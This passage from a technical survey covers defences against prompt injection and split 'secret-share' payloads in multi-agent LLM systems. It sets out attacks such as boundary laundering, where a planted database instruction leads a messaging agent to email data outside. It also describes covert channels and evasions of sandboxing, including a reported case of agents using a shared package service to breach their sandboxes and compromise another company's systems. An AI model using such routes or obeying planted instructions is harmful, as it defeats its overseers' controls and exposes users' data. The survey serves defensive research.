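| Variables only | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| Fides | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

Without a policy, Fides let through 21 attacks because its planning model could open an untrusted variable and continue, so the check before each tool call is essential. Protection also reduced task completion, from 84% for the basic agent without a policy to 50% for Fides with one. Part of this loss is hard to avoid because more than 40% of the tasks in the banking and Slack environments require the agent to look at data before it can choose its next action. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 16 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent under the same policy.

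The researchers labelled as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. A real operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from, so the zeros show what happens when the labels are right.

Fides also doesn't guarantee complete secrecy, because it controls where data goes but not what someone can infer from the agent's choices. If the agent calls one tool when a secret value is high and another when it is low, anyone who sees the calls learns something about the value. Costa and colleagues accept this because, to block such inferences, Fides would have to forbid nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

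### Separate channels for instructions and data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data earlier. A planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before it sees any data. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model processes the untrusted text. An email can then change the value of a variable but cannot add a step to the program.

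*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this protection fails when several such agents work together. In the test, an orchestrator was asked to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database for it and another sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their programs. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added the email.

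The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because data that one agent handled as untrusted became a trusted instruction for the next. They also prove that if agents can call a tool and use the result in a later call, any system of two or more CaMeL agents with an untrusted tool can receive a request that makes boundary laundering possible.

The multi-CaMeL extension splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The variables keep their labels when they pass to another agent.

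To test it, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
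| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the benchmark gives little evidence of how much protection the strongest models would need against better attacks. The experiment also left CaMeL's data policies switched off. It tested whether attackers could change the agents' actions, but not the contents of permitted messages.

On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on every agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The losses were smaller for the two strongest models, at 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the program was written in advance and had no step for something that could be learned only from the data.

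For a split payload, the separation changes which model can combine the shares. If four workers' reports travel as variables, no planning model reads any of them. But a quarantined model that summarises all four has every share in its context. Like a merging agent without tools, it could rebuild a payload but not act on it. Multi-CaMeL thus offers good protection against payloads that tell an agent what to do, and little against payloads addressed to the final reader. (This is a derivation from the design, not one of the paper's findings.)

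A small amount of information can still reach the planning models. The program may contain a branch that sends one instruction if a tool returns a certain value and another if it doesn't. The receiving agent can tell which instruction it got, so each two-way branch can carry one bit of untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and allow it, because the user's request led to both branches.

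### Disposable child agents

Another approach lets an agent read untrusted data in a temporary copy of itself. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *APPA*. An agent can create a child that starts with the parent's transcript and labels. Before the child reads anything new, the parent fixes a form for its answer. The form may contain yes-or-no fields, numbers within limits and choices from fixed lists, but no free text. The child reads the data and fills in the form. Ordinary code checks the form's shape, returns the fields to the parent and discards the child's transcript.

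For example, a support agent might need to act on a report in a public issue tracker. Its child agent reads the web page and returns a ticket number, a severity and the name of the affected component. An instruction hidden on the page can influence the child, but its wording can't reach the parent. The child can still return a false severity, so Kravchenko and colleagues leave the operator to decide in advance whether to trust an answer in the right form.

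The child inherits everything its parent has read, so its exposure set contains the parent's shares as well as any in the new data. It may therefore be able to rebuild a payload that its parent cannot. The protection comes from how little the child can send back. The form doesn't restrict the child's tool calls, which APPA checks against the child's labels. Discarding the transcript doesn't undo anything the child has already done elsewhere.

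The evaluation covered 6,600 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, a public benchmark, and 20 longer office tasks called Bench-Corp. Half the runs used prompts that encouraged the agent to follow planted instructions. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with APPA's protection, while 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded in unprotected runs on Bench-Corp. The protected agents completed 64.2% to 91% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompts.

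Child agents contributed much of the system's usefulness. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks, but only 56.5% without the ability to create child agents. APPA also did better than two versions of Fides on Bench-Corp, though this is weak evidence about Fides itself, because their policies lacked several of the rules that the tasks tested.

There were no attacks in 1,320 runs, but the runs repeat 44 task designs, so they aren't independent. If they were, the true attack rate would probably be below about 0.2%. Counting each design once raises that upper limit to nearly 7%.

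The four tested systems divide the work between code and models in different ways:

| System | What ordinary code enforces | What depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent | The agent in the conversation gets only the selected data | Choosing the data that the task needs |
| Fides | Restricted data stays in variables, and every tool call passes a label check | Making the plan and answering questions about hidden data |
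| Multi-CaMeL | No tool output enters another agent's instructions | Writing the program and processing untrusted text |
| APPA | A child's answer fits the form, and its transcript disappears | Giving true answers |

### When a sensitivity label misses a share

Suppose a filter labels each message "public" or "confidential" according to its content. In the earlier example modulo 11, the payload is 7 and two of the shares are (1, 10) and (2, 2). Neither share alone reveals anything about the payload, so even a perfect filter would label both "public". The join of two "public" labels is also "public", so a reader with both shares can compute a confidential value from a context labelled "public".

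The filter judged each message correctly. But joining a label with itself leaves it unchanged, so two items labelled "public" are still labelled "public" when combined, even if together they reveal something confidential. Adding more levels of sensitivity doesn't help, because two shares on the same level still join to that level.

Inherited labels work better when the payload itself has a label. Suppose the payload in the earlier XOR example, 1011, is a confidential key, and an agent acts as dealer. Before reading the key, the agent draws the first share, 0110, at random and sends it out labelled "public". It then reads the key and computes the second share, 1101. Anything the agent writes after reading the key inherits the label "confidential", so the second share cannot go to a reader cleared only for public data.

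This protection extends to every access structure. Shares that a dealer makes without the payload are independent of it, so no set of them can rebuild it. The unlabelled shares therefore always form a forbidden set. In a threshold scheme, at most t − 1 shares can be unlabelled, and a reader can safely hold that many.

The argument holds only if tracking is complete, including the inferences from an agent's choices that Fides leaves uncontrolled. The payload must also be labelled, which is realistic for a stolen password but not for a malicious program that an outsider splits before any piece enters the system. The pieces of such a program may be labelled "untrusted", like every ordinary web page and email. That label can keep them away from a planning model, but it does not show whether a quarantined model has one piece or all of them.

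### Labels that list sources

A label can also record where data came from. Costa and colleagues describe labels that list everyone who could have written a document. The join of two labels is the union of their lists, so if A, B and C may have contributed to one text and B, C and D to another, a text that combines them gets the label A, B, C, D.

That union is also how a reader's exposure set grows, so a system that carries such labels computes exposure sets while it runs. The following rule applies their idea to shares. Costa and colleagues did not propose or test it. Give every original message a number, let each derived text list all the messages that could have influenced it, and refuse any message that would make a reader's list too long. With a limit of two, the rule works like this:

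| Next message | Messages on its label | Reader's list if it gets in | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1's report (message 1) | 1 | 1 | admit |
| Worker 2's summary of that report (message 2) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | admit |
| Worker 3's report (message 3) | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | keep out |
| A copy of worker 1's report | 1 | 1, 2 | admit |

The labels list messages rather than agents because a second report from worker 1 could carry another share. That report counts as message 4, which the reader isn't allowed to read. The reader could still pass on such a message by using a variable, as in Fides.

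The rule works only if the list covers all the information the agent can still use, including notes it saved from earlier tasks. The rule also counts each message as one share, so the designer has to limit the size of messages as well as their number.

### How much fits through a narrow exit

Forms and fixed lists of options limit size in a way that code can check. Suppose k workers, each with one share, report to a reader, and the exit from each worker passes at most c bits. Let Zᵢ be what gets through from worker i, which depends only on that worker's share. If any t − 1 shares reveal nothing about the payload S, then neither do the first t − 1 messages. Each of the others can add at most c bits, so

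I(S; Z₁, …, Zₖ) = I(S; Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁) + I(S; Zₜ, …, Zₖ | Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁) ≤ 0 + (k − t + 1) × c

When k = t, the bound is c, so a perfect scheme in which any t of these messages restore the payload can deliver at most c bits, however many workers take part. This agrees with Karnin and colleagues' rule that each share must be at least as large as the secret.

A dealer who gives up some secrecy can deliver a larger payload. With five messages of six bits each, the payload can be at most 6 bits if any four messages must reveal nothing, 18 bits if any two must reveal nothing, and 30 bits if the dealer just cuts the payload into slices. A designer who doesn't know which method the dealer uses should plan for the largest figure, k × c, which is 30 bits here.

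The number c has to cover everything a source sends during a task. A form with three fields and four options in each has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible answers, so each completed form carries at most 6 bits. A worker that fills in the form twenty times can send up to 120 bits. Two workers who send twenty forms each could use XOR to split a 120-bit payload between them, and neither worker's forms would reveal any of it on their own. With 22 forms each, they could split a 128-bit key.

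Number fields need more care than lists because they can allow many more values. APPA's example form has a ticket number, a severity and a component. If the ticket number can be anything up to 999,999, it carries almost 20 bits. Four severities add 2 bits and eight components add 3, for a total of about 25. If the code looked up the ticket number instead of letting the child write it, only 5 bits would remain. Returning no answer is one more option, but it adds very little here.

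Fides's labels include the type of an answer, because a yes or no can carry far less information than free text. But the labels don't track the total number of bits across answers. The join of two yes-or-no types is still the yes-or-no type, so a context with twenty such answers can have the same type label as a context with one. This follows from Costa and colleagues' definitions, although their experiments didn't use the restricted answer types. Limiting the total therefore requires a counter, which the message lists described above could provide if each entry also recorded its maximum size in bits. The code would add up the sizes on a reader's list and close the exit when the total reached the allowance.

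These calculations assume that a child can pass information out only through the form. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude covert channels, such as the timing of an answer, from their guarantees. If a child can take longer over some answers than others, or if a parent can see how often a child failed and tried again, the true capacity is larger than the calculated one.

### The cost of labels that never come off

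Once an agent has read one confidential item, everything it writes is labelled confidential, and so is everything that other agents write after reading its messages. As these restrictive labels accumulate, they eventually block much of the system's ordinary work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a better layout can reduce this *label creep*.

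The experiments were simulations that used no language model. In the main ones, teams of five agents ran random tasks of 20 dependent tool calls, with some calls marked as sensitive. An agent that received sensitive information kept the sensitive label for the rest of the task. The measure of damage was the proportion of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

The best layouts sent each result directly to the agent that needed it. With four sensitive calls, a layout that routed everything through a central orchestrator did about five percentage points worse than this ideal, a hierarchy about four and a ring about three. Layouts with more direct connections suffered less damage (a rank correlation of −0.96). Adding agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialised agents. But even the ideal layout lost some usefulness, because some agents needed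 the sensitive results.

Direct connections help because no relay picks up a label for data it only passes on. They also keep shares away from relays, but letting all agents communicate freely still isn't safe. The simulated agents sent only what the task required, while a compromised agent would use every channel it had. A designer would have to control 190 channels among 20 fully connected agents, compared with 20 if each agent connected only to an orchestrator.

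Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need *declassification*, a controlled way to remove a label. Shares make this dangerous because a reviewer who examines one message at a time will correctly find nothing in a share that justifies keeping its label. A safer reviewer would check the payload's other possible carriers before releasing a message, which again requires a record of what the recipient already has.

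### Tracking labels through a model

An interpreter can follow the steps of an ordinary program and often tell which inputs affected a result, but a language model mixes everything in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label tracking through models an open problem, and for now the only safe rule is to give each output the labels of all its inputs. After a few exchanges, almost every text has almost every label, so the labels no longer help to tell texts apart.

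Even the tracking outside the model has gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the CaMeL interpreter, which they extend, can miss an influence that works through a branch the program did not take. Their proof assumes that the interpreter catches every dependence, which the current software does not do.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests several ways to make labels more precise, including measuring how many bits an output carries about a labelled input, and changing or removing an input to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Either could reduce label creep in ordinary work, but both have trouble with true shares. In the four-bit example, the share 1101 carries zero bits about the key, so a system that measured this exactly would remove the share's confidential label and leave the key unprotected. Changing the key wouldn't reveal the connection either, because the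 share is uniformly random whatever the key is. The test would work only if it kept the dealer's random numbers fixed. Keeping every label is therefore safer here, even though it is less accurate.

Costa and colleagues mention a method that avoids part of this problem. It finds the messages that seem to matter for a response, then has the model write the response again with only those messages in context. The omitted messages cannot contribute a share to the new text, so removing them from its source list is justified. The choice of messages could still reveal a little about the omitted ones.

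### The case for isolation

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that isolation should be the basis of agent security. Their survey organises attacks by the boundary where separation first fails: between user and agent, agent and tool, decision and action, one agent and another, or the system and its environment. In prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning alike, something crosses a boundary and gains authority it shouldn't have. The survey suggests that dividing memory and privileges between agents may be a more lasting defence than filtering prompts.

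The experiments above support much of this. The policies in Fides and the separate channels in multi-CaMeL stopped attacks that succeeded when the defence relied on the models alone. A form also limits a capable model as strictly as a weak one, whereas a filter may fail when attackers improve. However, isolation prevents agents from completing some tasks, and the labels grow. Stronger models lost fewer tasks in several tests, which gives some reason to expect the drawbacks of isolation to shrink.

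Checking each boundary isn't enough for split payloads, however. Jing and colleagues define a violation as a transfer that exceeds the trust, authority, capability or state that its interface allows, and they stress that crossing an interface is not unsafe in itself. Every share could pass such a check. To catch the complete set, the rule for an interface would have to depend on what the recipient has already received. Jing and colleagues' definition allows such a rule because it includes the state at each interface, but they don't develop the idea. They also say that isolation between agents has been studied less systematically than attacks through users and the environment.

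Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a restriction has to keep its meaning as work passes from one agent or tool to another. For example, an agent may have permission to read a document but not to send it to an outside service. They also list the conditions each kind of control depends on. For information-flow systems, these include accurate labels, known sources and sound rules for release. If any agent or tool drops the label, the next agent receives the content as an ordinary message.

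An isolation method covers only the routes that its code checks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face during internal evaluations. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a service for downloading software packages, which they used to communicate with each other and reach the internet. The restrictions on direct connections did not stop them, because the package service made the requests on their behalf.

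## Can a system withhold the piece that would complete the set?

Whether a share is dangerous depends on what its recipient already has, so a rule for releasing shares needs a record of past releases. Financial firms face a similar problem. An analyst who advises one oil company must not see a rival's confidential files, but an analyst who has seen neither company's files can safely open either one.

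### The Chinese Wall policy

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a formal access rule. All the files about one company form a *company dataset*, and the datasets of competing companies form a *conflict-of-interest class*. A reader may open a file if it belongs to a dataset the reader has already opened, or to a class in which the reader has opened nothing.

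Suppose a firm has data on Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may open any of the three first. Once she opens one oil company's data, the system must refuse her the other's. She may still open Bank A's data, because banks and oil companies are in different classes.

The system records every access in a table with a row for each reader and a column for each file. A fixed list of permissions can't replace this table. Brewer and Nash give the example of an employee who falls ill. Before a colleague takes over his dataset, the managers have to know whether she has already opened a conflicting one, and they can't learn that from a list of what she may open.

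In secret-sharing terms, any two datasets in a class form an authorised set, and the policy limits each reader to one dataset per class. The policy also works for the earlier example, where a reader needs A and B, or C and D. If A and B are in one class and C and D in another, a reader can collect any of the four harmless pairs but neither of the dangerous ones. But if B and C together are also enough, B conflicts with both A and C, which don't conflict with each other. The designer then has to put all four shares in one class, which also blocks harmless pairs such as A and C.

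A more general rule avoids this problem. The code refuses an item if that item and everything the reader has already received would together contain an authorised set. Under a threshold scheme, this is the limit on a reader's source list described earlier, where the code counts the reader's distinct sources and refuses the t-th.

### Readers that also write

A user can get around the rule if another user copies information for them. In Brewer and Nash's example, one user can read Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's data into Bank A's files, the second can read about both oil companies. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a dataset only if that user can't read confidential data from any other dataset.

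Sandhu (1992) points out in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* that, under this rule, an analyst who has read two companies' data can't write anything, and one who has read a single company's data can write only to that company's dataset. An orchestrator under the same rule that had read two workers' reports couldn't produce an answer.

Sandhu's solution separates people from the programs they run. An analyst may work for both a bank and an oil company, but each program running for her handles only one company's data. He also labels every file with all the companies whose information it contains, and forbids labels that name two competitors. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, relaxes the writing rule and prevents indirect leaks by adding new walls while the system runs. *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model* credits Lin with finding, in 1989, a major flaw in Brewer and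 Nash's original proof.

For agents, the source-listing labels described earlier do the same job as Sandhu's. The designer also has to decide who counts as one reader. Brewer and Nash apply the rule to people, because anyone who could open each file through a different program would evade it. Sandhu can apply it to programs because he trusts the person running them. A human analyst's restrictions remain because she can't forget a file on request, but an agent that restarts with an empty context and has saved nothing has lost the shares it read, so its count can return to zero. If the agent can later retrieve notes it kept or messages it sent, the old count still applies. An agent could also give each child agent it creates a fresh allowance and then collect their answers, so the children should share their parent's allowance unless they can reply only through a narrow form.

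Brewer and Nash prove that a class with five companies needs at least five analysts if each dataset is to have a reader. With a counter of threshold t, n sources need at least n/(t − 1) agents, rounded up. More may be needed if analysts choose their own datasets. If five analysts each work for a different car maker and all choose Oil Company A as their oil client, none of them may then open Oil Company B's dataset. Agents can run into the same problem if they use their allowances on whatever arrives first, and an attacker could exhaust an agent's allowance by sending it worthless messages.

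### Letting agents judge each request

A counter treats every source alike, but if the pieces are plain facts, the agents holding them might be able to refuse only the dangerous combinations. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this in 119 scenarios, with data divided among several agents so that no single table was sensitive. In one example, the tables separately link customer IDs to names, customer IDs to purchases, and products to health conditions through insurance claims. Together they show that John bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, which suggests he is checking himself for a heart condition, though he has no diagnosis of one.

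The test also included harmless conclusions that required several tables, so a defender that refused everything would score badly. The attacker, Qwen3-32B, queried the agents one at a time. The researchers gave it a correct plan, so that weak planning wouldn't make the defences look better than they were. Each defending agent knew what kinds of data the others had, but not the contents.

The simplest defence asked the agents to reason step by step before answering. Other versions added the risky combination of facts and then the attacker's earlier questions. In the *theory-of-mind* defence, an agent also considered what the asker already knew and was trying to find out. Two further defences used votes, and one vote to block was enough to refuse an answer. One had a single agent vote several times, while the other had all the agents vote after seeing one another's exchanges with the attacker.

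The first figure in each cell is the percentage of sensitive inferences that failed, and the second is the percentage of benign ones that succeeded:

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| With the risky combination | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| With the combination and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
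| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| One agent voting several times | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| All agents voting on pooled histories | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Plain reasoning gave Qwen and Gemini no measurable protection. The first figure counts every failure by the attacker, whatever the cause. With Qwen defending, the attacker succeeded in 68.9% of sensitive cases, the same rate as for benign requests, so the defenders didn't distinguish between the two. GPT-5 did, with success rates of 29.5% for sensitive cases and 63.6% for benign requests.

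Information about the risky combination and the earlier questions barely helped Qwen or Gemini. With the same information, GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of sensitive inferences with no loss of benign success. The theory-of-mind defence raised blocking to between 89% and 97% for all three models, but it lowered benign success by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 13 for Gemini and two for GPT-5.

The pooled vote blocked between 86% and 90% of sensitive inferences, and benign success was slightly higher than with plain reasoning for every model. Each percentage rests on at most 119 cases, so a gain of a few points could be chance. How much pooling the histories contributed is also unclear, because Qwen did about as well overall when one agent voted several times. Patil and colleagues also report how often a defence both blocked a sensitive inference and allowed the benign one paired with it. The best result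 was 61.8%, for Gemini with the pooled vote, so this defence still failed at one or both tasks in nearly four pairs in ten.

All the questions came from one attacker that followed a plan, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defences would work against someone who rephrased refused questions or asked them under several names.

### Why judgement fails for true shares

In the theory-of-mind and voting defences, the researchers had told the agents which combination of pieces was dangerous, which in secret-sharing terms is the authorised set. The pieces also had readable meanings, so an agent could recognise a request for names as the missing part of a combination that already included purchases and insurance claims.

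An agent can't recognise a true share from its content, and may not even know that its report contains one. Better reasoning about the asker's aims might still help it notice a suspicious pattern of questions, but a reader that routinely receives reports doesn't have to ask anything unusual. In that case, the system would have to count sources or track where each text came from.

Counting sources can block the benign work that Patil and colleagues' agents tried to preserve, because the benign conclusions, like the sensitive ones, need data from several agents. A counter that admitted only one source would block every inference of both kinds. Its two scores would average 50%, the same as Qwen's with plain reasoning. A counter is useful only where honest tasks need fewer sources than the attack does, or where a designer can divide the work between readers.

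A counter does have one advantage. Its refusals depend only on who has read what, so they reveal nothing about the text it protects. A refusal based on content, by contrast, can reveal that content. In the earlier takeover example, if agents answered questions about seven of the firms and refused only those about the eighth, the refusal would identify the target.

The pooled vote can also give a defending agent enough shares to rebuild the payload. Suppose any three shares are enough, and an attacker has obtained one from each of two agents. When it approaches a third, the vote puts the two earlier answers in that agent's context, alongside its own share. The third agent then has all three shares, even if the vote stops the attacker. Patil and colleagues' experiments used honest defenders, so this risk didn't arise. A counter can avoid it by storing only the names of the sources each reader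 has received. Ordinary code can check this list without showing the reports to a language model.

### Limiting what each agent reveals

If every agent revealed very little, a system might not need to count releases at all. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ask how such small leaks add up in a pipeline. Agent i has a secret Sᵢ, receives the previous agent's output, and passes its own output Oᵢ to the next. The adversary sees only the last output, O_N. If the secrets are independent and each output reveals at most εᵢ bits about its own agent's secret, Asif and Amiri prove that

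I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2^(N−1) × ε₁ + … + 2 × ε_(N−1) + ε_N

For five agents that each leak up to 0.1 bits, the bound is 3.1 bits. Asif and Amiri conclude that leaks can grow exponentially with pipeline length, and that leaks near the start matter most.

The doubling comes from the way the proof adds up the leaks, because the same assumptions also give a much lower bound. Let Gᵢ be the information that output i carries about the first i secrets together. Then

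Gᵢ = I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) + I(Oᵢ; S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁ | Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ + Gᵢ₋₁

The last term is at most Gᵢ₋₁ because agent i learns about the earlier secrets only from the previous output, a step that Asif and Amiri's own proof contains. Applying the inequality from the first agent to the last gives

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ ε₁ + … + ε_N

This is 0.5 bits for the five agents. Leaks in this model can therefore accumulate, but they can't amplify one another. The lower bound is derived from the paper's assumptions but doesn't appear in the paper. It has the same form as the earlier bound for agents without a common source.

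In the experiments, Asif and Amiri trained pipelines of two to five small open-weight models to keep their outputs from revealing each agent's secret. The secrets included representations of private prompts and internal routing information. During training, a separate network estimated how much each output revealed, and the models incurred a penalty for it. These are the results for LLaMA-7B on medical questions:

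| Pipeline | Average estimated leak | Attacker failed to infer the secret | Benign success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, ordinary training | 0.49 | 42% | 95% |
| Two agents, with the penalty | 0.06 | 81% | 89% |
| Five agents, ordinary training | 1.05 | 21% | 87% |
| Five agents, with the penalty | 0.14 | 70% | 81% |

The penalty greatly reduced the leaks and lowered benign success by six percentage points in both pipelines. Asif and Amiri interpret the rise from 0.49 to 1.05 as the amplification that their bound predicts. But each figure is an average of how much each agent's output reveals about that agent's own secret. Given those individual leaks, the theorem limits how much information the final output contains about all the secrets together. The experiment shows that individual agents leaked more in longer pipelines, but it does not test the exponential growth.

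The theorem also assumes separate, independent secrets, whereas a dealer splits one payload. Suppose the first two agents each hold an XOR share. The first agent's output reveals nothing about the payload, so a penalty based on the payload has nothing to reduce. If the second agent repeats the first share and adds its own, the whole payload appears at once. A penalty could apply at that point, but only if the system's trainers knew the payload.

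### Readers who pool what they hold

A counter for each reader fails when readers pool the shares they have received. With a threshold of t, each reader can collect t − 1 shares. If the dealer has made enough shares, two readers with none in common can hold 2t − 2 between them, which is at least t for any threshold of two or more. Sandhu makes the same point about consultants, who can exchange confidential information by telephone whatever the computer allows.

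A *joint counter* applies the limit to a group's combined sources. If the designer thinks up to c readers might cooperate but doesn't know which, the code has to check every group of c that includes the reader making the request. With 20 readers and groups of three, that is only 171 checks per request.

The cost to ordinary work is larger. If readers get equal allowances and different sources, each may receive at most (t − 1)/c sources, rounded down. To cover 12 sources, a designer needs the following number of readers:

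| Threshold | No readers cooperate | Any two may cooperate | Any three may cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 | impossible |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Readers can share sources without raising the joint count, because a source that two of them have read counts once. In the extreme case, every reader could safely receive the same t − 1 sources, but then nobody would read the others.

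The code needs a record of which identities belong to the same party, as well as of who might cooperate. Sandhu assumes that each person has exactly one account and leaves administrators to ensure this. Agents are much easier to duplicate than employees, so an attacker who can create new ones freely could start each with a count of zero. The code also has to check and record each release in a single step. Otherwise, if a group has t − 2 shares and two members request different new ones at once, both requests could pass and the group would have t shares.

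The record must also last as long as any reader keeps what it has received. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of agent privacy, concludes that existing controls cover two risks least well: information that becomes sensitive when someone combines several answers, and inference over a whole session. Of the controls it compares, only information-flow control addresses both. The survey lists accounting for a privacy budget over a whole session as an open problem. If the agents belong to different organisations, each organisation sees only its own side of an exchange, so none can keep a complete joint count unless they all report releases to a common record.

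A joint counter can carry information between readers. Suppose two readers share an allowance with one place left. If the first takes it, the second's next request fails, so the second learns what the first did even if they can't exchange messages. One refusal carries at most one bit, but readers could repeat this whenever their counts return to zero. A designer can close this channel by assigning sources to readers before the run, so that one reader's requests don't affect another's. This also stops worthless messages from using up an allowance. But if an agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs another source, it can't fetch it, even if it is still below the limit.

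## How do shared workspaces and memory reconnect isolated agents?

Agents that never message each other can still communicate if one writes where another reads. A *shared store* is any memory, file area, cache or log that more than one agent can write to or read from. In a graph of who reads whom, it adds a path from every writer to every reader. Giving 20 agents access to one folder takes 20 connections and links all 190 pairs.

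A store also connects agents that run at different times, because a saved entry can reach an agent that starts a month later, while a message goes to one that is already running. Suppose one agent saves a share in a folder on Monday, and another saves a second share there on Tuesday while doing an unrelated task. A designer who counts shares separately for each task finds only one in each, but an agent that opens the folder on Wednesday gets both.

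In the earlier layout with four workers, two sub-orchestrators each read two workers' reports, so neither could rebuild a payload with a threshold of three. If the workers also save their drafts in a project folder that both sub-orchestrators can open, each sub-orchestrator can collect all four shares and rebuild the payload.

Most agent systems have several stores, and designers don't think of all of them as channels:

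| Store | Who writes to it | How a share reaches a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch files and project folders | Agents working on a task | An agent lists the folder and opens a file |
| Caches | Any agent that requests something | The cache returns or displays what another agent requested |
| Retrieval indexes | Programs that load documents, and agents that add notes | A search returns entries similar to the query |
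| Long-term memory | Agents, during or after a session | Software adds relevant entries to a new context |
| Logs | Software that records what agents write | A monitor, a person or a debugging agent reads the log |
| Summaries | An agent or program that condenses earlier work | One entry carries material from many sources |

An agent's exposure set includes every entry it could retrieve from an index. Each query may return only the five most similar entries, but the agent can send more queries. The set also includes file names, because an agent that lists a folder reads every file name in it, and a name can hold a share.

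### Two halves of a calculation

Agents can use one another's entries in a shared store without knowing that it is shared. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of four agents that all ran the same model. In each group, two agents had arithmetic problems they could solve alone, and the other two each had half of a calculation.

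In one run, the first of two agents had to find C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and the second had to find C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838. Both had to report C_A times C_B, but neither had the other's number. Apart from a lucky guess, each could reach the answer only by getting the missing factor from the other.

Each agent had at most 20 steps. At each step it could list the names in the store, read a value, save a value or submit its answer. The instructions described the store as a way to avoid recomputing intermediate work on long assignments. They didn't mention other agents, and no entry showed who had written it.

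In this run, all four agents first listed the store and found it empty. The pair then saved their halves, 34 and 39, under the names C_B and C_A from the task text. They listed the store again, read each other's values and submitted the correct answer, 1326.

A second researcher from the same group rebuilt the environment from a written protocol, without access to the original code or results. The two labs exchanged cryptographic fingerprints of their designs and data before comparing outcomes. The separation was imperfect because the first lab ran most of its main trials after seeing some early figures from the second.

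The planned sample was 50 runs per model in each lab, or 100 for two of the Gemini models in the first lab. The table leaves out runs in which a technical fault removed one of the paired agents:

| Model | Runs with a read of another agent's entry, first lab | Second lab | Runs in which both paired agents were right, first lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
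| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | too few valid runs | 34 of 50 | too few valid runs |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
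| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

These differences don't follow the companies' ranking of their models. OpenAI's lowest-tier model read other agents' entries in most runs, while Google's Pro model never did. Claude Haiku 4.5 read them far more often than the higher-tier Claude Sonnet 5.

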